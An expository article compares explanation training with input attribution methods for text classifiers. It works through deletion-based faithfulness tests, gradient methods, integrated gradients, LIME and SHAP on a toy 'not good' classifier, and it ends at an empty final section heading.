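# Training models on human explanations compared with input attribution for text classifiers

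## Two ways to get an explanation of a text classifier's decision

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news articles by topic. Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024) formally define the task in *From outputs to insights* as assigning one or more labels from c classes to a sequence of words x = [x₁, x₂, …, x_l].

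People often want to know why a text got its label, but this is hard to find out with modern classifiers. Older systems described a text by features that a person could read, such as which words occurred in it and how often. In *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) trace the difficulty to newer networks, which often have billions of parameters and represent text as long lists of numbers that have no plain meaning individually.

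Researchers have developed two families of methods for explaining a text classifier's decisions. Input attribution scores how much each word contributed to a trained classifier's decision. Explanation training trains the classifier on explanations that people wrote or text they highlighted, either to change what it relies on or to make it produce its own explanations.

### From words to a probability

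The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector that is usually several hundred numbers long. During training, an algorithm adjusts the embeddings and all the model's other parameters to make the correct labels more probable.

From the embeddings the network computes a score for each class. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, …, s_c into probabilities that add up to 1:

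$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If "positive" scores 2 and "negative" scores 0, the probability of "positive" is e²/(e² + e⁰) = 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, and the probability of "negative" is about 0.12. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

Many current classifiers are transformers, networks that mix information between tokens by attention. Each layer computes a new vector for every token as a weighted average over the tokens of the text, and the weights in that average are called attention weights. They can be used as an explanation, with a large weight on "horrendous" taken as a sign that the word mattered. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) takes the top layer's weights at one special token, whose vector represents the whole text, and averages them over the layer's parallel attention units.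 But by the top layer, the vector at "horrendous" also carries information from the words around it, so a weight on that position reflects more than that word. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives this mixing as the likely reason why attention weights do not in general explain predictions faithfully.

### What each family needs and what it changes

Input attribution requires a trained model and a text, but no annotators. Gradient methods calculate how the output responds to tiny changes in the embeddings, while perturbation methods such as LIME and SHAP run the model on altered copies of the text. Both produce one score per token and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Some of these methods need access only to the model's outputs.

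Explanation training changes a classifier's parameters using a set of texts, each with a label and a human explanation of that label. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) describes several ways to use the explanations. One adds a term to the training loss that penalises the model when its attributions differ from the human highlights. Another trains the model both to classify the text and to predict the explanation. A third uses one component to produce an explanation and another to classify from that explanation alone. A fourth translates written explanations into rules for labelling more data. Some researchers use explanations to reduce the number of labelled texts they need. Others want better results on out-of-domain data (texts from a different source than the training texts) or less reliance on spurious correlations, which are features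 that predict the label in the training data without being a reason for it.

Highlighting adds a moderate amount of work for annotators. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, report from several studies of sentiment and topic labelling that asking for highlights at most doubles annotation time, and that the overhead falls with experience. The extra time needed for written explanations is less clear. Hartmann and Sonntag suspect that writing takes longer than highlighting, but they found no study that compared the two.

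The two families overlap more than this description suggests, because a loss term that penalises attributions needs an attribution method to compute them. Researchers use attribution to find out why a particular classifier gave a particular label, whereas they train on explanations mostly to get another classifier that, if the training works, bases its decisions on reasons people would accept. They still have to check whether the training worked, and often use attribution to do so.

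### Highlights and sentences

Human explanations of labels come mainly in two forms. A human rationale is the set of words in a text that a person marked as the reason for its label. A free-text explanation is a reason written out in sentences. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, gives the example of a film review that begins "this film is extraordinarily horrendous" and then refuses to waste any more words on the film. The label is "negative", and a human rationale for it is "extraordinarily horrendous". A free-text explanation of the same label might read, "The reviewer hated the film so much that even writing about it seemed a waste." This explanation relies on the idea that people who refuse to discuss a film usually dislike it, which highlighting words in the review cannot express. That limitation hardly matters for sentiment,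 but it matters more for tasks in which the reason lies outside the text. Wiegreffe and Marasović expect free-text explanations to be more useful for those tasks.

(The vocabulary is a mess. Herrewijnen and colleagues found "rationale" in use for human highlights, for free-text comments and for highlights that a model produced. Here a human rationale is always a person's highlight.)

Highlights vary in how much they cover. In the review above, "extraordinarily horrendous" is enough to justify the label, but it leaves out the refusal to waste words, which is also negative. Some annotation instructions require every relevant word, but most require only enough to support the label. The original highlights in a widely used set of film reviews were incomplete, so DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller ones for part of the set. Incomplete highlights become a problem when somebody treats them as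 the right answer, because a classifier that relied on "waste" will then appear to have relied on the wrong word.

Annotators do not fully agree with each other. On 96 film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). That is respectable, but they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own vote, which tends to raise the score. Herrewijnen and colleagues reviewed many studies and concluded that agreement on rationales is often low.

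Some "human rationales" are built from sentiment ratings rather than from reasons people gave. For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, crowdworkers rated the sentiment of individual phrases. Wiegreffe and Marasović explain that researchers can merge the phrases whose rating matches the sentence's label and use the result as a highlight. Ferreira and colleagues trained their models on such highlights.

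### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be good: faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Highlights on a text are faithful if they mark the words the model relied on, and plausible if they mark the words a person would have chosen.

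Suppose that the subtitled films in some training data happened to get good reviews, and that a classifier learned to label reviews "positive" based only on whether they contain the word "subtitled". It labels "a wonderful subtitled drama" as positive. An explanation that highlights "wonderful" is plausible but unfaithful, because readers would accept it even though the word had no effect on the label. A developer needs the faithful explanation, which highlights "subtitled", because it shows what is wrong with the classifier, even though it seems implausible.

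Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting. They also point to systems in which a separate component learns from human explanations to justify the model's output. Its training rewards justifications that sound right, without requiring them to reflect how the model reached its output.

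Jacovi and Goldberg advise keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. If people already knew how the model reasoned, they would not need the explanation, so their approval can only measure plausibility. Measuring whether explanations help people do a task better does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would perform better, although the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and they call for a graded measure of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgement.

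### Testing an explanation by deleting words

The two best-known graded measures come from ERASER, a benchmark in which DeYoung and colleagues put seven datasets with human rationales into one format. Both measures work by editing the text and running the classifier again. Write m(x)ⱼ for the probability that the model gives to class j on text x, where j is the class it predicted for the full text, and write r for the highlighted words. Then

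$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

where x∖r is the text without the highlighted words. Sufficiency is the drop in probability when only the highlighted words remain, so (slightly confusingly) lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the highlighted words go, and higher is better.

Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on the full review of the horrendous film, 0.85 on "extraordinarily horrendous" alone, and 0.40 on the review without those two words. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, which is very good because the two words alone produce nearly the same probability as the full review. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, so removing the two words cuts the probability by more than half and changes the prediction. A person would still call the remaining text negative, but comprehensiveness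 measures only the classifier's response. Either value can also be below zero. A comprehensiveness below zero means the classifier became more confident after the words were removed, which is a bad sign for the explanation.

Attribution methods give tokens scores, so someone has to choose how many of the top-scoring tokens count as highlighted. One option in ERASER is to take as many as people highlighted on average in that dataset. Another is to average the results over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. DeYoung and colleagues do not claim that these are the best possible measures, and they describe how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

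### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing attribution scores with human rationales. Ferreira and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Plausibility AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen rationale token scores higher than a randomly chosen non-rationale token. Random scores give 50%, and 100% means that every rationale token scores higher than every non-rationale token.

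Suppose an attribution method gives these scores to the opening of the review: "this" 0.05, "film" 0.30, "is" 0.05, "extraordinarily" 0.20, "horrendous" 0.40. Pairing each of the two rationale tokens, "extraordinarily" and "horrendous", with each of the other three tokens gives six pairs. "Horrendous" scores higher than all three, and "extraordinarily" scores higher than "this" and "is" but lower than "film". The rationale token scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the plausibility AUC is 5/6, or about 83%.

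AUC can make a method look better than it is when people marked only a small part of a long text, as Ferreira and colleagues warn. If a text has 101 tokens and its only rationale token ranks eleventh, that token outscores 90 of the 100 others, for an AUC of 90%, yet none of the ten top-scoring tokens is the one the person marked. Measures based on precision, the share of top-scoring tokens that are rationale tokens, give lower scores in such cases. Here, average precision is 1/11, or 9%. ERASER uses one such measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

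One explanation method can be more plausible than another but less faithful to the model. In 2019 DeYoung and colleagues explained one film-review classifier in several ways. Attention weights agreed better with the human rationales than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on the precision-recall measure, and LIME barely beat random scores, which got 0.259. But deleting the words LIME chose lowered the classifier's confidence more, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Sufficiency was almost the same for the two methods, at 0.093 and 0.097. In 2024 Ferreira and colleagues ran normalised versions of the deletion tests on six methods, and top-layer attention was not among the three best.

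### A classifier small enough to check by hand

With a real classifier nobody knows the true reasons for a decision, which is why faithfulness is so awkward to test. A toy classifier avoids the problem. Let g be 1 if the word "good" is present in the text and 0 if not, and let n do the same for "not". The score for "positive" is

$$s = 2g - 4gn$$

and the score for "negative" is always 0. A text with "good" but no "not" scores 2, which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.88 for "positive". "Not good" scores 2 − 4 = −2, and the probability falls to 0.12. A text without "good" scores 0 whether or not it contains "not", and both classes get 0.50.

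For "not good" the classifier predicts "negative" with probability 0.88. There are three possible highlights, and the deletion tests rate them as follows.

| Highlighted words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| "good" | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| "not" and "good" | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The best highlight depends on the measure. Marking both words scores better on sufficiency, because the classifier leans toward neither label when given only "not". Marking only "not" scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing it leaves "good" and flips the classifier's label, while removing both words leaves the classifier at 0.50.

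The product gn causes this. Adding "good" to a text raises the score by 2 if "not" is absent and lowers it by 2 if "not" is present, so "good" has no single effect on the score. Jacovi and Goldberg list, among the assumptions behind explanations that score each word, that words contribute independently, which is false for the words in "not good".

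## Gradient-based attribution on a negated sentence

The toy classifier gives "not good" a score of −2 for "positive", from the formula s = 2g − 4gn with both words present. Gradient methods estimate how much each word contributed to that −2. The three most common methods disagree about both words, and the formula shows why. The attributions below are for the "positive" score, so a negative attribution means the word pushed the classifier toward "negative".

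### What the gradient measures

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as an input changes by a tiny amount. Nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, but its embedding is a list of numbers, and those can change. If token i has the embedding eᵢ = (eᵢ₁, …, e_id), the gradient of the score with respect to that embedding is a list of the same length:

$$\nabla_{e_i} s = \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{i1}}, \ldots, \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{id}}\right)$$

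Each entry is the rate at which s changes as that one number increases and everything else stays fixed. The software first runs the network forward to compute s, then applies the chain rule backward from s to the embeddings. This single backward pass produces the gradients for every token.

In the toy classifier, g and n act as embeddings that are one number long. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial g} = 2 - 4n \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial n} = -4g$$

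With g = n = 1, the gradient is −2 for "good" and −4 for "not". The value for "good" is negative because "good" lowers the score when "not" is present.

### From a vector to one number per token

A real embedding has hundreds of entries, so its gradient does too, and an attribution method has to reduce them to one number. Plain saliency takes the length of the gradient vector, its L2 norm:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} s \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{ij}}\right)^2}$$

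Input × gradient takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding:

$$\text{input} \times \text{gradient}_i = \sum_j e_{ij}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{ij}}$$

If a token has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (3, −4), its saliency is √(9 + 16) = 5 and its input × gradient is 6 − 4 = 2. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists two more reductions that researchers have used, the sum of the absolute values (7 here) and the mean (−0.5). The same gradient can therefore produce a large positive attribution or a small negative one, so a paper that reports only "gradients" leaves out important information about how the scores were computed.

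Saliency is never negative, so it measures how sensitive the score is to each word but not whether the word raised or lowered it. On "not good", it gives 2 for "good" and 4 for "not", so the score is more sensitive to "not".

Input × gradient can be positive or negative. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain its appeal by comparing it with a linear model, where people routinely multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see what the feature added. Here, the gradient takes the place of the coefficient. The product can also be read as an estimate of how much the score would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

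Both inputs are 1 in "not good", so input × gradient gives −2 for "good" and −4 for "not". These add up to −6, although the score is only −2. Each attribution is correct by itself, since removing "good" moves the score from −2 to 0 and removing "not" moves it from −2 to 2. But the term −4gn disappears when either word is removed, so input × gradient counts it in full for both words, which gives 2 − 4 − 4 = −6. The attributions therefore measure the effect of removing each word separately, but they are not shares of the score.

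### Saturation

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. If the score has already levelled off there, the gradient is close to zero, no matter how much the word did to raise the score. Researchers call this saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so saliency and input × gradient are both 0, even though x is the only input and accounts for the whole rise.

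Softmax probabilities level off in the same way. Once a class has a probability of 0.999, raising its score further hardly changes the probability. This is one reason to compute gradients of the score instead of the probability.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method compares the text with a baseline, an input meant to carry no information, and collects gradients on the way from one to the other. Write x for all the numbers in the text's embeddings, x′ for the corresponding numbers in the baseline, and F for the output to explain. The attribution of the k-th number is

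$$\text{IG}_k = (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text. The integral is the average gradient along that line. For each number in a token's embedding, the attribution is this average gradient multiplied by the number's change from the baseline to the real text. The token's attribution is the sum of its numbers' attributions.

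On the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full increase in the output.

For "not good" and an all-zero baseline, both inputs equal α at each point on the path. The attributions are

$$\text{IG}_{\text{good}} = \int_0^1 (2 - 4\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0 \qquad \text{IG}_{\text{not}} = \int_0^1 (-4\alpha)\,d\alpha = -2$$

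The attributions add up to −2, the score, because integrated gradients always satisfies completeness, the property that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). By the chain rule, the rate at which F changes along the path is the sum over all inputs of the gradient times the distance travelled. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in F. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. An attribution of −2 then accounts for −2 of the change in score, as well as showing how the input compares with its neighbours.

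Completeness determines the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it between the words. A path that adds "good" before "not" would give 2 to "good" and −4 to "not", and the reverse order would give −2 to "good" and 0 to "not". Both pairs also sum to −2. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal attributions to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. In the toy classifier, it splits the shared term −4gn evenly, so "good" gets 2 − 2 = 0 and "not" gets −2.

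So a word can affect the prediction even when its attribution is 0. Removing "good" from the text would raise the probability of "positive" from 0.12 to 0.50, but the word's attribution is 0 because two effects of the same size cancel out. A reader who sees only the 0 cannot tell that this happened. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

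Gradient-based attribution can also give implausible results for negation in real classifiers. In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) applied integrated gradients to a sentiment classifier that labelled "I am not unhappy" as positive. The method gave "not" very little weight, which they considered wrong because the word is essential to the meaning. This is a judgement about plausibility. They could have tested faithfulness by deleting "not" and running the classifier again.

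### Computing the integral

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so the software replaces it with an average over m points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues take the point at the end of each step, α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. With four steps, the toy classifier gives these gradients:

| α | Gradient for "good" (2 − 4α) | Gradient for "not" (−4α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | −1 |
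| 0.50 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.75 | −1 | −3 |
| 1.00 | −2 | −4 |
| Average | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The gradient for "good" changes sign halfway along the path, where "not" becomes strong enough to reverse it. The two attributions are −0.5 and −2.5, which sum to −3. The correct total is −2, so the error can be detected without knowing the right attributions. Using more steps reduces the error. Here m steps give a sum of −2 − 4/m, so 40 steps bring the error down to 5%. A single step gives −6, which is also the sum for input × gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that input × gradient is the one-step version of integrated gradients from a zero baseline.

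Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of its correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum every time. The check catches numerical error, but passing it does not make the attributions more faithful. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023), increasing the steps from 50 to 250 for a BERT sentiment classifier cut the gap between the sum and its correct value from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness barely changed, from 0.345 to 0.352.

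The attributions also depend on whether F is the score or the probability. For saliency and input × gradient, switching to the probability of "positive" multiplies both words' attributions by the same factor (0.105 for "not good"), so their ranking stays the same. For integrated gradients, the factor varies along the path. The attributions become about 0.035 for "good" and −0.416 for "not", so "good" now appears to have pushed the prediction very slightly toward "positive". The two values sum to the change in probability from 0.500 to 0.119.

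### Which baseline means "no text"?

Integrated gradients explains the difference in score between a text and its baseline, so the attributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline for "not good" is the text "good", only n changes along the path. "Good" then gets 0 and "not" gets −4, the full drop from a score of 2 to a score of −2. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case with the product of two inputs and conclude that each set of attributions is valid for its own baseline.

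Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to contain no signal and to have a score near zero. For images, they use a black picture, which is still a real input. Text has no obvious equivalent, and researchers have mostly tried three substitutes.

The first baseline is the all-zero embedding, which Sundararajan and colleagues chose for text. They acknowledge that it corresponds to no valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero is a natural way to represent a word with no importance. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no recognisable pattern in its integrated gradients results and speculates that the zero baseline was the main cause. On BERT, Bastings and colleagues found that integrated gradients from zero did exactly as well as input × gradient at finding words they had planted, whether it took 100 steps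 or 1,000. One possible reason is that BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size right after the embedding layer. Shrinking all the embeddings together would then change little in the later layers, so most of the path would add little information.

Another option is the padding token, which software adds to short texts to bring them to a common length. Enguehard objects that the model never learns a meaning for this token, so its embedding could lie near that of a real word. He prefers the mask token, which hides random words that BERT has to guess during its initial training, and so stands for an unknown word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares the two by the near-zero criterion. With 25 tokens, the model's output was 0.05 for a mask baseline and 0.80 for a padding baseline. With one token, both were around 1.4, so even the mask token was far from neutral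 at that length.

In Enguehard's experiments, replacing padding with the mask token raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients on the BERT classifier from 0.235 to 0.345, a much bigger gain than extra steps gave. But Bastings and colleagues note that the mask token also has a weakness, because it does not occur in the later training that turns BERT into a classifier.

Any choice of baseline also requires deciding how to treat the markers that the software adds at the start and end of a text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) keeps them the same in the baseline as in the text. Their attributions are therefore zero, and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to the words.

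GPT-type models, which learn by predicting the next token, usually have no mask token. Enguehard suggests using padding as the baseline for them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rejects both padding and zeros for such models, because they never learned to treat either one as missing information. The model in that paper has a usable baseline because it learned from masked text, but this does not help explain GPT-type models.

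### Points that correspond to no word

Each word in the vocabulary is a separate point in the embedding space, so a straight line from the mask token to "good" passes through vectors that belong to no word. In the toy classifier, α = 0.5 means a text in which "good" and "not" are each half present. The toy formula can still be computed for such an input, but a real network was not trained on inputs like this, so its gradients on them may have little to do with how it treats actual text.

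Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line used in integrated gradients with a path through points on or near real words. In Enguehard's tests with a padding baseline, their method scored higher on comprehensiveness than ordinary integrated gradients for all nine combinations of model and dataset. With the mask token as the baseline, it scored lower for all nine. Enguehard concludes that the gaps between words may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought.

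Enguehard worries more about moving every word at once, since a mixture of half-changed words may form a sentence with a different meaning. He instead moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and leaves the others in place. This gave higher comprehensiveness than ordinary integrated gradients in seven of the nine combinations, but the attributions no longer sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and for an all-mask baseline. On "not good", with zero standing in for the mask token, the attributions before normalisation are −2 and −4, which match the input × gradient values and have the same double counting.

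### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also work backward through the network, but they replace gradients with other quantities. DeepLIFT runs the network on the text and on a baseline, then uses the ratio between the change in each unit's output and the change in its input. Because it measures the whole change, it can detect a unit's effect even if the unit's output has levelled off by the end. LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, repeating this until it reaches the input. In both methods, as in integrated gradients, the attributions add up to a fixed total. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that the two methods can give different attributions for two networks that compute exactly the same function, and constructed a pair for which this happens.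 Sarpong and Commey nevertheless list both methods as free of this problem under their standard rules, which is hard to reconcile with that example. They also warn that DeepLIFT's close relationship to integrated gradients does not hold in networks with attention, including all transformers.

### Cost

Saliency and input × gradient each need one forward and one backward pass per text, however long the text is. DeepLIFT needs one extra forward pass for the baseline, and LRP needs no extra passes. Integrated gradients with m steps needs m forward and m backward passes, plus a forward pass on the baseline to check the sum. With 50 steps, it needs 51 forward and 50 backward passes, many of which can run in parallel. Enguehard's variant repeats the path for every word, so a 25-word sentence at 50 steps takes 1,250 passes in each direction. Explaining 2,000 full-length film reviews this way took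 about five days for BERT on a single graphics card. For long texts, Enguehard recommends using fewer steps. With 10 steps, his variant needs about as many passes for a 25-word sentence as ordinary integrated gradients needs with 250, and it still had higher comprehensiveness on the BERT classifier, 0.373 against 0.352.

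## Perturbation-based attribution on the same sentence

Perturbation-based methods run the classifier on altered copies of a text and compare the outputs. Saha and colleagues call them model-agnostic because they treat the model as a black box. They can therefore be used when gradients are unavailable. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, note that many commercial systems show users only the outputs.

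With two words there are only four possible copies, counting the original and the empty text. The toy classifier s = 2g − 4gn gives them these scores for "positive":

| Text | "not good" | "good" | "not" | (empty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP all work from these four scores. They disagree because they give the scores different weights.

### Leave-one-out

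Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn and records how much the output falls. Write F(x) for the output on the full text and x∖i for the text without word i. Then

$$\text{LOO}_i = F(x) - F(x \setminus i)$$

Leave-one-out gives −2 − 0 = −2 for "good" and −2 − 2 = −4 for "not". Input × gradient gave the same values, but in a real network it only estimates the effect of deleting a word, which leave-one-out measures directly.

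*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the probability of the predicted class as the output. For "not good", the predicted class is "negative", and the attributions are 0.38 for "good" and 0.76 for "not". Each attribution equals the word's comprehensiveness as a one-word highlight, because the calculation is the same. Leave-one-out therefore always picks the single word with the highest comprehensiveness, which gives it an advantage in any comparison that uses that measure.

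The output can also be the probability of the correct label, which helps find the causes of mistakes. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) looked for words whose deletion improved a sentiment model's predictions. One was "revelatory", which praised an actor's performance in a negative review that called the film flat.

Leave-one-out can miss words when any one of them is enough to produce the same score. Suppose another classifier gives "positive" a score of 2 if a text contains "good" or "great" or both. Deleting either word from "good, great" leaves the score at 2, so both attributions are 0, even though these words are the only reason for the score.

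### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which deletes several words at once. It works in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random set of words deleted.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present.

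The coefficients of the formula are the attributions. If zᵢ is 1 when word i is present in copy z and 0 when it is not, and π(z) is the copy's weight, the fit chooses the constant b and the coefficients wᵢ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(F(z) - b - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many words can have a coefficient, so that people can read the result.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the standard software does. By default it makes 5,000 copies. For each one it picks at random how many distinct words to delete, from one to all of them, and then which ones. All occurrences of a word go together, so LIME cannot separate one "not" in a review from another. If t is the share of distinct words deleted, the weight is

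$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight falls. At the default of 0.25, the original text has a weight of 1, a copy with half the words deleted has 0.50, and an empty copy has e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003.

For "not good", the result depends on the weight given to the empty text. If all four texts have equal weight, each coefficient is the average score with the word minus the average score without it. For "good" that is (−2 + 2)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0, and for "not" it is (−2 + 0)/2 − (2 + 0)/2 = −2. The fitted formula is 1 − 2n, where n is 1 if the text contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and it is off by 1 on every text.

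If the empty text gets no weight, the formula 4 − 2g − 4n fits the other three texts exactly. For the empty text it predicts 4, but the real score is 0. The attributions are now −2 for "good" and −4 for "not", the same as for leave-one-out. The default weights produce nearly the same attributions if the four texts appear equally often in the sample.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the text. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and reporting the result to the user. On the toy classifier, this check would flag 0 and −2 but not −2 and −4, although the classifier is the same and only the weights have changed.

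LIME behaves as hoped on simple classifiers. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that on a linear classifier, each word's attribution is approximately its coefficient times its value in the input. But they know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, which can change an attribution's sign. In one of their examples, the attribution of "came" was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

### Shapley values and SHAP

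Leave-one-out measures a word's effect in one context, the full text. A Shapley value averages the effect over every context. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their SHAP method on it. Let N be the set of all d words in the text and v(S) the output when only the words in S are present. The attribution of word i is

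$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when word i is added to the words in S. Sarpong and Commey explain that the fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random order. A word's value is therefore the average change in output when it is added, taken over every possible order of the words.

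"Not good" has two orders:

| Order of arrival | Contribution of "good" | Contribution of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | 2 − 0 = 2 | −2 − 2 = −4 |
| "not", then "good" | −2 − 0 = −2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 0 | −2 |

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also gave 0 and −2, because it too splits the shared term −4gn evenly. The two methods differ on the probability of "positive", where the Shapley values are 0 for "good" and −0.381 for "not", while integrated gradients gives about 0.035 and −0.416. Shapley values use only texts in which each word is fully present or fully absent, so the curve of the softmax between those points does not affect them.

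In "good, great", each word contributes 2 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second. Averaging over the two orders gives each word an attribution of 1, whereas leave-one-out gives each word 0.

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness proof. Among methods that give each word one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties. They satisfy completeness, as integrated gradients also does; they give a missing word 0; and if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's attribution does not fall. Leave-one-out lacks completeness, since its attributions of −2 and −4 do not sum to −2. The proof is persuasive only to the extent that these properties are desirable, and someone who wants to know the effect of removing "not" does not need completeness.

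Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses the right weights. Their version, Kernel SHAP, gives a copy with k of the d words present the weight

$$\pi = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, so the formula has to fit both exactly. For "not good", this means b must be 0 and the two attributions must sum to −2. The other two texts have equal weights, and the sum of their squared errors is smallest when "good" gets 0 and "not" gets −2.

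These weights are very different from LIME's. In a ten-word text, Kernel SHAP gives a copy with one word deleted the same weight as a copy with one word left, 0.1, and a copy with five words left only 0.0014. LIME's default weights for the same three copies are 0.98, 0.02 and 0.50. (Equal weights also gave the Shapley values for "not good", but in longer texts they generally do not.)

So far we have treated a missing word as deleted. Lundberg and Lee's definition treats it as unknown, and v(S) is the average output over all texts that contain the words in S. Suppose "good" and "not" each occur in half of all texts, independently of each other. If we know only that "good" is present, the expected score is 0, halfway between 2 and −2. If we know only that "not" is present, it is −1, and if we know nothing, it is 0. The Shapley values become −0.5 for "good" and −1.5 for "not".

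That average is hard to compute for real text because it requires knowing which words tend to occur together. Lundberg and Lee suggest simplifying it by assuming that the inputs are independent. This assumption is plainly false for words, and researchers who apply SHAP to text often just replace each missing word with a fixed token.

### Choosing between the attributions

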